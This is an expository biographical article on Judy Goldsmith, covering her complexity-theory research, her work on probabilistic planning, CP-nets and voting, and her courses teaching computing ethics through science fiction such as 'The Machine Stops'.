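# Judy Goldsmith: from computational complexity to computing ethics at the University of Kentucky

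## Training in complexity theory and early academic posts

Judy Goldsmith is an American computer scientist and a professor at the University of Kentucky, where she has taught since 1993. She trained as a mathematician and spent the first decade of her research on computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or other resources any algorithm needs to solve a given problem. In 1996 she also began working on artificial intelligence, mainly on preferences and planning under uncertainty. Later she began teaching computing ethics through science fiction, co-wrote a textbook on it, and won several awards for mentoring students.

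Goldsmith earned an A.B. in mathematics at Princeton in 1982, then an M.A. (1985) and a Ph.D. (1988) in mathematics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with a doctoral minor in computer science. Her adviser, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Judith Anne Goldsmith*, was Deborah Joseph, a complexity theorist who had written her dissertation under Paul Young at Purdue. Joseph and Young both became Goldsmith's co-authors. According to the University of Kentucky's *Bio, Judy Goldsmith*, she was then a research instructor at Dartmouth College (1988–90), held a visiting professorship for women at Boston University with National Science Foundation support (1990–91), and was an assistant professor at the University of Manitoba (1991–93). Kentucky hired Goldsmith as an assistant professor in 1993 and promoted her to associate professor in 1998 and full professor in 2005.

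### Problems, translations and completeness

Most of complexity theory concerns decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input. If the inputs are written as strings of 0s and 1s, a decision problem can be treated as the set of strings for which the answer is yes. Solving the problem then means testing whether a given string belongs to the set. Goldsmith's early papers often use the word "set" in this sense.

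A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given a suitable hint. One example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow knows of no method for finding such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. The general problem, Clique, is to decide whether a given network has k members who are all linked to one another, where k is part of the input.

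An efficient translation from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each input of the first into an input of the second with the same answer. For example, one problem asks whether a network has k members who are all linked to each other, and another asks whether it has k members with no links among them. Linking every unlinked pair and unlinking every linked pair translates each problem into the other, so a fast algorithm for either one would also give a fast way to solve the other.

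A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it. Examples include Clique and satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. There are tens of thousands more, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would mean that P equals NP. Fortnow still listed whether P equals NP as an open question on December 3, 2026.

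A "hard" problem here may take less than exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, so we can no longer safely assume that SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Its running time could still grow faster than any polynomial. Even so, current software often solves or approximates the instances of NP-complete problems that people care about, which is why Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than to give up.

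The larger class PSPACE matters for Goldsmith's later work on planning. It contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try each possible hint in turn and erase it before writing the next. The computation may take a very long time, because n bits of memory can go through 2ⁿ different states. A PSPACE-complete problem is a problem in PSPACE into which every other problem in PSPACE translates, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

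### The isomorphism conjecture

"Polynomial Isomorphisms", in the title of Goldsmith's dissertation, "Polynomial Isomorphisms and Near-Testable Sets", refers to a special kind of translation between problems. A polynomial-time isomorphism pairs off the inputs of two problems one to one and runs efficiently in both directions. Swapping the links and gaps in a network is an example, because doing it twice restores the original network. Two isomorphic problems are in effect a single problem under two labelings. Ordinary translations can send many inputs to the same output or be impossible to undo efficiently.

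In 1976 Leonard Berman and Juris Hartmanis conjectured that all NP-complete sets are isomorphic. As *Computational Complexity* (2003) explains, they had shown this for the natural NP-complete sets known at the time. Those sets can all be padded. For example, a program can add irrelevant material to a SAT formula without changing whether it is satisfiable, and can recover that material afterwards. Any NP-complete set that can be padded this way is isomorphic to SAT, a theorem that *Reconstructing Sets of Strings from Their k-way Projections* (2025) still uses.

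A proof of the conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. If P equaled NP, a set with a single member would be NP-complete, because a translator could solve the original problem outright and output that member for yes and any other string for no. But a set with one member cannot be paired off with SAT, which has infinitely many. A refutation would not necessarily settle P versus NP. No refutation appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the theoretical computer science results that OpenAI had released by October 7, 2026. On that evidence, the conjecture was still open in late 2026.

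When Goldsmith began working on the isomorphism conjecture, her adviser doubted it. According to the survey *Isomorphism Conjecture*, theorists at first believed the conjecture, until Joseph and Young raised serious objections based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If such a function is one-to-one and does not shrink its inputs drastically, using it to encode every member of SAT produces a set that is still NP-complete, but the obvious way back to SAT is hard to compute. A less obvious relabeling might still exist, so the argument gives a reason to doubt the conjecture but does not refute it. The argument also depends on the existence of one-way functions, which would itself imply that P and NP differ.

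Goldsmith and Joseph (1986), in *Three results on the polynomial isomorphism of complete sets*, studied the isomorphism conjecture partly through oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers, in one step, any question about membership in some fixed set. Giving every algorithm access to the same oracle creates an alternative setting in which to test a conjecture. Goldsmith and Joseph constructed an oracle A for which all NP-complete sets are isomorphic to that setting's version of SAT. Their result concerns a mixed version of the conjecture, in which the translations that define completeness run without the oracle but the isomorphisms may use it.

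Their second result, in contrast, gives a time limit T(n) such that, among the problems solvable within it, some complete sets translate into each other but are not isomorphic. Completeness here has a broader meaning, with translations that may use a bounded number of questions instead of one. The same argument yields an oracle D for which NP itself has non-isomorphic complete sets. A proof of the conjecture therefore cannot be one that would work equally well for algorithms with an oracle, as many of the field's standard arguments would.

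Ko, Long and Du had used diagonalization, building a set in stages to rule out every candidate isomorphism in turn. In their third result, Goldsmith and Joseph proved that no simple modification of that argument could produce non-isomorphic sets that are complete for exponential time.

The two returned to oracle worlds in a 1993 journal article, *Relativized isomorphisms of NP-complete sets*. According to the survey, such worlds on the whole suggested that the conjecture may be false. They also complicated the argument based on one-way functions, because *One-Way Functions, Robustness, and the Non-Isomorphism of NP-Complete Sets* contains a world in which the supposed connection between such functions and non-isomorphic complete sets fails.

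### Near-testable sets

The second half of the dissertation's title refers to a new property of sets. *Near-Testable Sets*, a technical report by Goldsmith, Hemachandra and colleagues (1988), also presented this property. When all strings are listed in order, shorter ones first, a set S is near-testable if an efficient program can tell, for any string x, whether membership changes between x and the string just before it, written x − 1. If S(x) is 1 when x is in the set and 0 when it is not, the program must compute whether S(x) + S(x − 1) is odd or even.

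In this example with the first five binary strings, the empty string is outside the set, and the second column gives the test's answers.

| String | Change from the string before? | Changes so far | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – | 0 | no |
| 0 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 | no | 1 | yes |
| 00 | yes | 2 | no |
| 01 | yes | 3 | yes |

If 01 starts outside the set, three changes leave it inside. An odd number of changes reverses the starting answer, and an even number restores it.

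In principle, the same count decides membership for any string. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 strings shorter than 100 bits, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and the count must go through all of them to reach the first string of 100 bits. At a billion tests a second, that takes about 40 trillion years. The program needs little memory, however, because it stores only its place and one bit for odd or even. Every near-testable set is therefore in PSPACE.

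Is there a shortcut? Probably not in general. The journal version, *Near-testable sets* (1991), relates the property to a class called parity-P, whose problems ask whether the number of valid hints for an input is odd. Near-testable sets belong to parity-P, because each change in the count can serve as a hint. More surprisingly, every problem in parity-P translates one to one into a near-testable set. A running tally shows how this is possible. Lay the candidate hints for an input in a row and record, after each, whether the number of valid ones so far is odd. The record changes exactly where a valid hint stands, and checking one hint is easy. At the end of the row stands the answer to the parity problem. (Running through the row a second time brings the tally back to even before the next input begins.)

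So the hardest near-testable sets are as hard as anything in parity-P. Every problem in NP can be translated into them with the help of random choices. Goldsmith and her co-authors also proved that if one-way functions exist, some near-testable sets lie outside P. In that case, an efficient test for every local change would not be enough to decide membership efficiently.

Both topics in the dissertation's title bear on the question of whether isomorphisms preserve near-testability. An isomorphism relabels the strings, so two strings that were neighbors may end up far apart, and a test of neighbors may no longer be useful. The 1991 article defined a broader class that isomorphisms do preserve. This class still lies within parity-P, and the article conjectures that it is strictly smaller. *Self-Reducible, P-selective, Near-testable, and P-cheatable Sets* (Goldsmith, Joseph and Young, 1988)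 examined how near-testability and other kinds of internal structure affect a set's complexity.

### Small guesses and the turn to AI

Another line of work started from the hints in NP. An NP algorithm guesses a hint and then checks it, and the guess may be as long as a polynomial in the input's length. Jonathan Buss and Goldsmith studied much shorter guesses in "Nondeterminism within P" (1993). Consider a network of 1,000 people. Naming one of them takes about 10 bits, so guessing three mutual friends takes about 30 bits, and a program can try all billion or so possibilities. Guessing 300 mutual friends takes about 3,000 bits, and trying every possibility is infeasible. A guess of k log n bits has only nᵏ possible values, so if k is fixed, exhaustive search takes polynomial time and the problem stays in P. Limiting the guesses reveals differences between problems within P, which includes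 running times of both n and n¹⁰. Part of a problem's running time may come from searching and part from checking. As in P versus NP, one can ask whether the search is avoidable, but here the answer affects the size of the exponent.

With slightly longer guesses of, say, (log n)² bits, the number of possibilities outgrows every polynomial but stays far below 2ⁿ. This approach still yields results. *Group Isomorphism and the Polylogarithmic-Time Hierarchy* (2026) applies it to testing whether two multiplication tables describe the same group. For a group of 1,000 elements, each table has a million entries. The method is to guess an encoding whose length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the group's size, then verify that both tables fit it.

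In her University of Kentucky *Bio*, Goldsmith dates her activity in the AI community from 1996. The department's technical reports from that year support that date, and the university's *Judy Goldsmith's Papers, By Topic* shows how close her work in complexity theory was to her new work in AI. Report 267-96, "Limited Nondeterminism", is a survey by Goldsmith, Matthew Levy and Martin Mundhenk. Reports 268-96 and 269-96 are about the complexity of Markov decision processes (MDPs), a model of repeated choice in which each action earns rewards and leads to the next state with known probabilities. Mundhenk co-wrote all three reports.

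The university biographies give no reason for the move. In 1996, Goldsmith published an editorial, "Crisis or opportunity?", in the Complexity Theory Column of *SIGACT News*, but a title is weak evidence of a motive. The reports are better evidence of what changed. She was still studying how much time or memory a problem requires, but now the problems were in planning. She also continued her earlier work, publishing a paper with Steve Homer on the isomorphism problem in February 1996 and work on sets in NP until 2000.

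## Research on planning under uncertainty and preferences

The 1996 reports on Markov decision processes (MDPs) began a long effort to find out which planning problems are hard and why. In an MDP, a plan, or policy, determines the action to take at each step, which may depend on what has happened so far.

In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk replaced rewards for actions with goal states and measured a plan by its probability of reaching one. The change matters little for complexity, because one can rescale the rewards and turn each into a small chance of jumping to an added goal state.

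Their running example is building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A better plan is to dig until there is a moat, up to three times, and then build. It succeeds with probability 0.46875 and needs only 1.75 digs on average. A plan that can loop until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

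### Evaluating plans and finding them

Littman and his co-authors distinguished plan evaluation, which is deciding whether a given plan succeeds with more than a given probability, from plan existence, which is deciding whether any plan of limited size does. They limited the size because a plan too long to write down is useless. A program with a fast method for deciding plan existence could also construct such a plan by applying the method repeatedly to different possible pieces.

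The sand castle problem has only four states, but a problem with 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ states, more than a quadrillion. Planning software therefore uses compact descriptions, which specify how each action affects each fact. With compact descriptions, each problem in the table is complete for the class shown.

| Type of plan | Is this plan good enough? | Is there a good enough plan? |
|---|---|---|
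| Fixed sequence of actions | PP | NP^PP |
| Branching, without loops | PP | NP^PP |
| Looping | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Flexible order, judged by its best ordering | NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Flexible order, judged by its average ordering | PP | NP^PP |
| Flexible order, judged by its worst ordering | co-NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Any plan, of any size | – | EXP |

The last row comes from earlier work by Littman. In a plan with flexible order, some steps must precede others and the rest can go anywhere. One such plan for the castle allows two sequences, which succeed with probabilities 0.65625 and 0.671875.

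PP is a counting class in which the answer is "yes" when more than half of the possible hints are valid, whereas NP requires only one valid hint. Evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is a problem of this kind, because the sequence's probability of success is a sum over all the ways that chance could turn out. In NP^PP, an algorithm guesses a plan and then checks it with a PP computation. In co-NP^PP, a guess can establish a "no" instead of a "yes", as when a single bad ordering shows that a flexible plan can fail too often. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time.

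Littman and colleagues introduced a simpler problem, E-MAJSAT, to show that plan existence is complete for NP^PP. The problem is to decide whether one group of variables in a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. For example, suppose we choose x, and fair coin flips set y and z, in the formula (x and (y or z)) or (not x and y). The formula is true in three of the four cases if we set x to true, but in only two if we set x to false, so the answer is yes.

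| y | z | True if x is true? | True if x is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | yes | yes |
| false | true | yes | no |
| false | false | no | no |

Choosing x true succeeds with probability 3/4, and choosing x false succeeds with probability 1/2. Only the first is a majority, so the answer is yes, thanks to x true. (The official definition requires a formula built as an "and" of "ors". An equivalent one here is (not x or y or z) and (x or y).)

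Choosing x is like choosing a plan, and the coins are like the luck in carrying it out. If we choose every variable, E-MAJSAT becomes ordinary satisfiability, and if we choose none, it becomes a pure counting problem. With 100 coins, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, and we would also have to compare all the choices.

These results give a reason to look for small plans. When the domain is described compactly, finding an unrestricted plan is EXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm and is intractable in the worst case. Finding a small plan without loops is NP^PP-complete, which is probably also intractable but leaves more room for good heuristics. The gap widens when the planner cannot fully observe the current state. If the number of steps is also unlimited, the unrestricted problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case, while finding a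 small plan with loops is PSPACE-complete. Littman and Stephen Majercik soon built planners for compact domains based on this idea.

The effect reverses when the input lists every state. Finding the best unrestricted plan then takes polynomial time, because the plan can assign the best action to each state. But a small plan has to use the same step for many states, and deciding whether a good enough one exists is NP-complete.

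"The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning" won an honorable mention for the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize in 2003, according to the list of winners kept by JAIR, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Goldsmith's University of Kentucky biography calls the paper "The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Plan Existence and Evaluation", but no paper on her publication list has that title. It is probably a mix of the correct title and that of a 1997 conference paper by the same three people, "The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains".

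Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) gave a broader survey of Markov decision processes (MDPs) that run for a limited time in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*. They varied what the controller can observe, how compact the description is, what type of policy is allowed and how many actions there are relative to states. In almost every case, they found a known complexity class for which the problem is complete. If an MDP runs forever, with full information and an explicit list of states, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. With hidden information or a compact description, finding the best policy in polynomial time can be provably impossible. In an earlier version, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), the classes range from logarithmic space to exponential space.

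When the state is partly hidden, even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) showed that, for several such models, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best, or within a constant amount of it. Some of these results are unconditional, and others rest on standard assumptions about complexity classes. They do not rule out heuristics, which Goldsmith also worked on, including a series of faster MDP algorithms with Peng Dai.

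### Preferences and CP-nets

A planner needs to know which outcomes its user wants. Ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 outcomes, and few people would sit down and rank them all. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, uses a few short rules instead. Consider a diner with these three:

- The diner prefers fish to meat.
- With fish, the diner prefers white wine to red.
- With meat, the diner prefers red wine to white.

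Each rule compares dinners that differ in only one feature. Fish with red and meat with white differ in two, so no rule compares them directly. But we can get from meat with white to fish with red through two improvements, first switching the wine to red and then switching the meat to fish. This is the only route, because changing the food first leads to fish with white, the best dinner, and switching to red from there would make it worse.

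In a CP-net, one outcome dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. A CP-net is consistent if no outcome dominates itself.

In this example the wine depends on the food, but not the reverse. Earlier complexity results covered only nets without circular dependence. Such nets are always consistent, and under certain assumptions dominance testing is in NP or even P. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues dealt with the general case, with or without circular dependence, in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2008).

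Circular dependence can be reasonable. Their example is a diner who wants meat with red wine, red wine with meat, fish with white wine and white wine with fish. This net is consistent, and no other dinner beats meat with red or fish with white. The net becomes inconsistent if the diner wants a wine that suits the food but food that clashes with the wine. Starting from fish with white, the diner switches to meat, then to red wine, then back to fish, then back to white. Each switch is an improvement, yet the diner ends up with the original dinner.

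In general, testing for dominance and testing for consistency are PSPACE-complete. The proof translates planning problems into CP-nets. An outcome stands for a state of the world, and a rule stands for an action that changes one fact. A chain of improving flips then corresponds to a plan for getting from the start to the goal. Tom Bylander had proved in 1994 that this kind of planning, which involves no chance, is PSPACE-complete.

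An ordinary action may change several facts at once, but a flip changes only one, so Goldsmith and colleagues broke each action into single changes, with an extra variable to mark that the action is under way. For consistency, they first added a counter that advances with every action, so that no sequence of actions can return to an earlier state. They then added one action that leads from the goal back to the start. A cycle then exists exactly when a plan can reach the goal, so a fast test for cycles would also be a fast test for plans. A true CP-net must also have exactly one preferred value for each feature in every situation, which required a further construction.

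The result means that no algorithm can efficiently answer "would this person prefer A to B?" for every CP-net, unless P equals PSPACE. A program can still quickly check whether any single change would improve an outcome, and if none would, no other outcome dominates it. The problem becomes hard again when some outcomes are unavailable. If the kitchen can serve only fish with red wine or meat with white, the choice between them depends on a chain of preferences through meat with red, which the kitchen can't serve. The paper recommends looking for special classes of nets that allow fast tests, accepting methods that sometimes give no answer, and borrowing algorithms from planning.

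Goldsmith later worked on learning CP-nets by asking users questions and on generating CP-nets at random. Random nets are useful for testing dominance algorithms, because an algorithm that is impractically slow in the worst case may still be fast on typical nets.

### Advising students and welfare clients

Two projects in Kentucky applied this work to real advice. The Bayesian Advisor Project, which began in 2001 according to the University of Kentucky's *Judy Goldsmith's Papers, By Year*, modeled academic advising. A student choosing courses has much the same problem as the planner in an MDP, because each choice affects later options, grades are uncertain, and students want different things from a degree.

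The Welfare-to-Work Project addressed the work of case managers, who had to help clients plan a route into employment after the 1996 welfare reform in the United States. Dekhtyar, Finkel and colleagues described software to support that planning in *Adaptive decision support for planning under hard and soft constraints* (2005). A hard constraint is a requirement that every plan must meet, and a soft constraint is a preference that a plan may leave unmet.

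Someone has to supply the probabilities in an MDP. If the result of a training course depends on five yes-or-no facts about a client, a full table for that one action has 32 entries. People who know welfare work well may never have had to express that knowledge as numbers. The team included anthropologists and case managers as well as computer scientists. Dekhtyar, Goldsmith and colleagues reported in *Planning for success* (2009) that the collaboration led them to rethink how they used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, to represent an MDP, and to design a new format for collecting experts' knowledge.

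The resulting model was too complex for a standard MDP solver to handle efficiently. The complexity results make this unsurprising, although a worst-case theorem is weak evidence about any single model. In *Planning for Welfare to Work*, Yi, Finkel and Goldsmith (2008) described a planner that suggests one action at a time instead of computing a complete policy. It starts from the client's current situation and considers only situations reachable from there. After the client acts, it can plan again from the new situation. The advice is rough but quick, and a case manager needs only the next step. These papers describe building the model and the software, and are not evidence that clients did better.

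### Nicholas Mattei and the question of explanation

A Markov decision process (MDP) solver outputs an action and a number, but no reasons for the action. Goldsmith worked on this problem with Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist who later joined her in writing about ethics. In 2011, they and Thomas Dodson presented a system that generates natural-language arguments for an MDP's recommendations. A 2013 journal article, with Joshua Guerin as a fourth author, applied the system to academic advising, where an adviser who tells a student to take statistics next term should be able to say why. A 2014 paper drew lessons from building an advising tool.

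By then Goldsmith and Mattei had been writing together for several years. Their first joint paper on the University of Kentucky list is "The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying" (2009), written with four other authors. The list does not record who supervised Mattei's doctorate.

The lobbying paper belongs to computational social choice, the study of voting and other group decisions with the tools of computer science. A lobbyist has to decide which voters to pay without knowing for certain how they will vote. In 2012 Goldsmith and Mattei, with Andrew Klapper, published a similar study of how hard it is to arrange a tournament win through bribery or manipulation when information about the matches is uncertain. These problems resemble E-MAJSAT in that someone makes a choice and chance then determines whether it works. Hardness may protect an election from interference, but worst-case hardness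 is weak protection if typical elections are easy to manipulate. Goldsmith and Mattei also published an empirical study of voting rules and manipulation in 2012, with James Forshee, using large datasets.

Mattei and Goldsmith also applied CP-nets to voting. Between 2013 and 2015 they worked with Cristina Cornelio, Francesca Rossi and others on probabilistic CP-nets, in which the rules have probabilities. For example, if two thirds of a group prefer fish, one net can represent the whole group by giving that rule a probability of 2/3. In 2017 Mattei, Goldsmith and three co-authors published a long article in JAIR on random generation and dominance testing for CP-nets.

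Goldsmith, Mattei and Robert Sloan presented "Who is Watching You Eat?" at a 2014 workshop on preference handling, and a 2015 version in the magazine *AI Matters* added the subtitle "a noir preferences thriller". The title points to a privacy problem in research on preferences, since software has to collect a person's choices or answers to learn what they prefer. An app that has learned the three dinner rules can predict choices between dinners that the diner has never ordered, and a longer record of meals might reveal a religion or an illness. A CP-net compresses a person's tastes into a few rules, which makes it useful but also easy to store, copy and sell.

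### Voting and coalitions after 2015

Goldsmith began publishing papers on teaching ethics in 2015 but continued her theoretical research on elections in "The Complexity of Campaigning" (2017), written with Cory Siler and Luke Harold Miles.

Goldsmith also studied coalition formation through hedonic games, in which players divide into groups and each player cares only about who is in their own group. A division is stable, in one common sense, if no set of players would all rather leave and form their own group. Stability can be impossible even with three players. Suppose Ann's first choice is to pair with Bob, Bob's is to pair with Cat and Cat's is to pair with Ann, and everyone prefers either pairing to being alone or in a group of three. If Ann and Bob pair up, Bob and Cat would both rather be together. If Bob and Cat pair up, Cat and Ann would both rather be together, and if Cat and Ann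 pair up, Ann and Bob would. With many players, even deciding whether a stable division exists can be computationally hard.

From 2013 Goldsmith and Matthew Spradling studied a version of hedonic games in which players also care about roles, as they might when forming a team. In 2020 Jacob Schlueter and Goldsmith published "Super Altruistic Hedonic Games", about players who take others' happiness into account, and a second paper, on stability.

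The author index CSAuthors lists at least 141 publications by Judy Goldsmith from 1986 to 2024. Those from 2020 include a study of how agents can learn to reveal their beliefs strategically under social influence. A 2022 paper is about learning under changing demand in repeated Cournot games, where competing firms choose how much to produce. Goldsmith also published in three venues for technical research: the Algorithmic Decision Theory conference in 2021, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in 2023, and *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024.

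## Teaching computing ethics through science fiction

Goldsmith first used science fiction in her artificial intelligence course, as part of a replacement for exams. Goldsmith and Mattei (2011) noted in *Science Fiction as an Introduction to AI Research* that many computer science students graduate without ever reading a research paper. Many of these students enjoy science fiction, so Goldsmith used it to introduce them to AI research.

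### From science fiction to research papers

On the first day of class, Goldsmith asked the students' permission not to give exams, and about 2% requested one. In place of exams, each student chose one kind of project for the midterm, worth 20% of the grade, and another for the final, worth 25%. They could review a book, movie or game with significant AI content, survey the research on a topic, program an algorithm from a paper, give a talk, or write a short story based on real research. Book and movie reviews were by far the most popular.

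A review took several steps:

1. Weeks before the deadline, the student proposed a work, named its main AI themes and outlined the review.
2. Goldsmith and the student worked out, usually by email, which AI problem in the story interested the student most.
3. They built a reading list. Undergraduates had to read at least two peer-reviewed papers or chapters of advanced books, and graduate students three to five papers.
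4. The student wrote a review that compared the fictional technology with current research.

Goldsmith also spent about five minutes of each lecture on research and writing, including how peer review works and how to find the papers an article cites and the later papers that cite it. She graded the reviews mainly on whether students understood what they had read and could explain it.

One student wrote about the iris scanners in *Minority Report*, which identify people from a distance. He looked into image processing and camera lenses, and concluded that the obstacle was the hardware, because cameras of the time could not take sharp enough pictures from that far away. Earlier reviews were weaker, partly because Goldsmith did not yet insist on research sources. One of them argued that the "positronic brains" in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* were feasible because "Dana", the robot in *Star Wars*,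 had one. (The student presumably meant Data, from *Star Trek*.)

Students' average ratings of whether the course had stimulated them to read further in the area rose from 2.6–3.0 in four semesters without the assignment to 3.6–4.0 in three semesters with it, on a scale of 1 to 4. Ratings of the course's overall value rose less, from 2.8–3.4 to 3.4–3.9. Both increases were statistically significant, but the tests compared only seven semester averages, and the latest class had eight students. One enthusiastic student also praised "doing projects over exams", so the ratings are better evidence for the new format as a whole than for its use of fiction. Goldsmith and Mattei published an extended article on the method in *ACM Transactions on Computing Education* in 2014.

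### The ethics course and the case for fiction

In spring 2013, Goldsmith taught a new course at Kentucky called "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics". The class mainly discussed the stories themselves, rather than using them to lead into technical papers. Her main collaborator was Emanuelle Burton, a scholar of religion and literature who had written her dissertation on ethics in the Narnia books. Burton later moved to the University of Illinois Chicago, where every computer science major has to take her ethics course, as Barber (2019) reported in *What Sci-Fi Can Teach Computer Science About Ethics*.

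In *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* (2015), Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei argued that an unfamiliar setting gives students some distance from their own positions. A student with firm opinions about government surveillance may be more willing to think about surveillance on an invented planet. Burton and her co-authors drew on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote that readers become emotionally involved with characters without the personal jealousy and anger that distort decisions in real life. A strange setting can also make readers notice problems that seem ordinary or inevitable at home.

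The three worried that discussions of AI ethics paid too much attention to future technology and too little to present dangers. Science fiction could easily make this worse, so they chose stories that lead back to the present. For example, they showed Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* (1936), in which a worker struggles to keep up with an assembly line, and then discussed robotic factories, automated phone directories and self-driving cars. This approach works only if the teacher leaves enough time to discuss the present-day examples.

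Goldsmith and Burton also wanted students to learn to describe a moral problem before judging it. In *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important* (2017), they demonstrated this by applying three ethical theories to a real decision: whether an AI researcher should sign an open letter asking the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons.

Utilitarianism judges an action by its effects on everyone's well-being. Goldsmith and Burton compared a utilitarian analysis to the Markov decision processes used in Goldsmith's planning research, because both are used to find the choice with the highest expected total value. The researcher makes the moral decisions while setting up the model, before the calculation begins. She has to decide, for example, whether enemy soldiers count as much as soldiers on her own side, and how to weigh lost research funding against lives.

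Deontology judges an action by whether it follows a moral law or duty. A researcher who starts from "do not kill" will probably sign, but one who believes some wars are just, and that AI weapons would hit fewer civilians, may refuse. Two people with the same principle can also disagree if they have different expectations about how armies would use the technology.

Virtue ethics concerns character and habit. People who build robots that kill may gradually come to see them as normal. This could be a reason to sign even if one more signature has no effect on the United Nations, because the decision also shapes the researcher's character.

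None of the theories settles whether to sign, but each draws attention to different facts. Goldsmith made the same point on a slide in *Ethics Panel* (Kuipers, Nourbakhsh and Goldsmith, 2017): "Framing changes the question", and it also changes the answer.

### A lesson on "The Machine Stops"

In *Using "The Machine Stops" for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei described how to teach E. M. Forster's 1909 story. Its main character, Vashti, lives alone in a small underground room, as does everyone she knows. A worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medical care and conversation at the press of a button. She has about a thousand acquaintances but rarely meets any of them in person.

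Vashti's son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit. She goes, and is horrified when a flight attendant touches her on the way. Kuno tells her that he found a passage to the surface and spent several days outside, and that he now faces expulsion, which would mean death. Vashti returns to her room. In the following years, people start to worship the Machine even as it breaks down. They complain about moldy fruit and dirty bathwater, then stop noticing. When the Machine fails completely, Vashti leaves her room and finds Kuno in the tunnels. He tells her that people are living on the surface, and the two die together.

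Teachers can use the story to discuss constant connection without mentioning phones. Burton and her co-authors had found it difficult to discuss attention with students who were absorbed in their devices. In the story, Vashti blocks other calls for three minutes to talk to her son, and a flood of messages arrives as soon as she reconnects. Students can discuss how this affects her ability to think, then turn to their own lives.

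The Machine efficiently meets everyone's basic needs, so at first it looks like a success in utilitarian terms. But it also moves people across the world without their consent, when a room becomes free or for breeding. Burton and her co-authors read the story as an attack on utilitarian thinking. They also offer a possible defense of utilitarianism, that the Machine is maximizing the wrong thing. If a good life includes touch, sunlight and real choices, a utilitarian can condemn the Machine too.

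A deontological reading is about which laws deserve obedience. According to the Machine's rulebook, a parent's duties end "at the moment of birth". Vashti accepts this, although she feels there was something special about each of her children. Kuno seems to follow a law he finds within himself, as Immanuel Kant thought people should. For Kant, a true moral law applies universally. The Machine's rules are presented as universal, but Kuno discovers a world where they do not apply.

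Virtue ethics helps explain why Kuno's trip to the surface shocks Vashti, which a discussion of laws could miss. The trip was technically legal, but it was not "mechanical", her society's word for proper behavior. She and Kuno have different ideas of what a person should be, and each has habits to match. Vashti has learned to find light and touch disgusting. Kuno begins by walking up and down a railway platform until he is tired, to recover his sense of near and far. As he gets stronger, he explores further, and only then begins to imagine leaving.

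Students often prefer utilitarianism at first, perhaps because it resembles computation, but they tend to overlook some of the people affected. When they discuss replacing factory workers with robots, they may count the owners, shareholders and customers but forget the workers and the businesses where those workers spend their wages. This is a reason to teach a story that challenges utilitarianism. It also means the lesson isn't neutral between the theories, although Burton and her co-authors say they do not aim to show that one is better.

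They also argued against teaching ethics as a universal set of rules. Their example was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which American anthropologists criticized in 1947, during its drafting, for reflecting Western values. They claimed that scholars of ethics and anthropology agree that any universal rules will reinforce inequality to some extent. That overstates the agreement, since many philosophers defend universal human rights. A teacher can reject the claim and still use the method, because students need practice in describing problems even if some moral rules apply everywhere.

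### Ethics in general AI courses

Most AI teachers cannot give a whole semester to ethics. Goldsmith, Burton, Mattei and three other AI researchers wrote a guide for them, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017). It recommends covering the ethical issues that AI raises, the three theories and at least one case study, in a single lecture if necessary. Students can work on another case in groups as homework. The guide advises students to learn each theory separately before combining them, and not to assume that the best solution is one that all three support.

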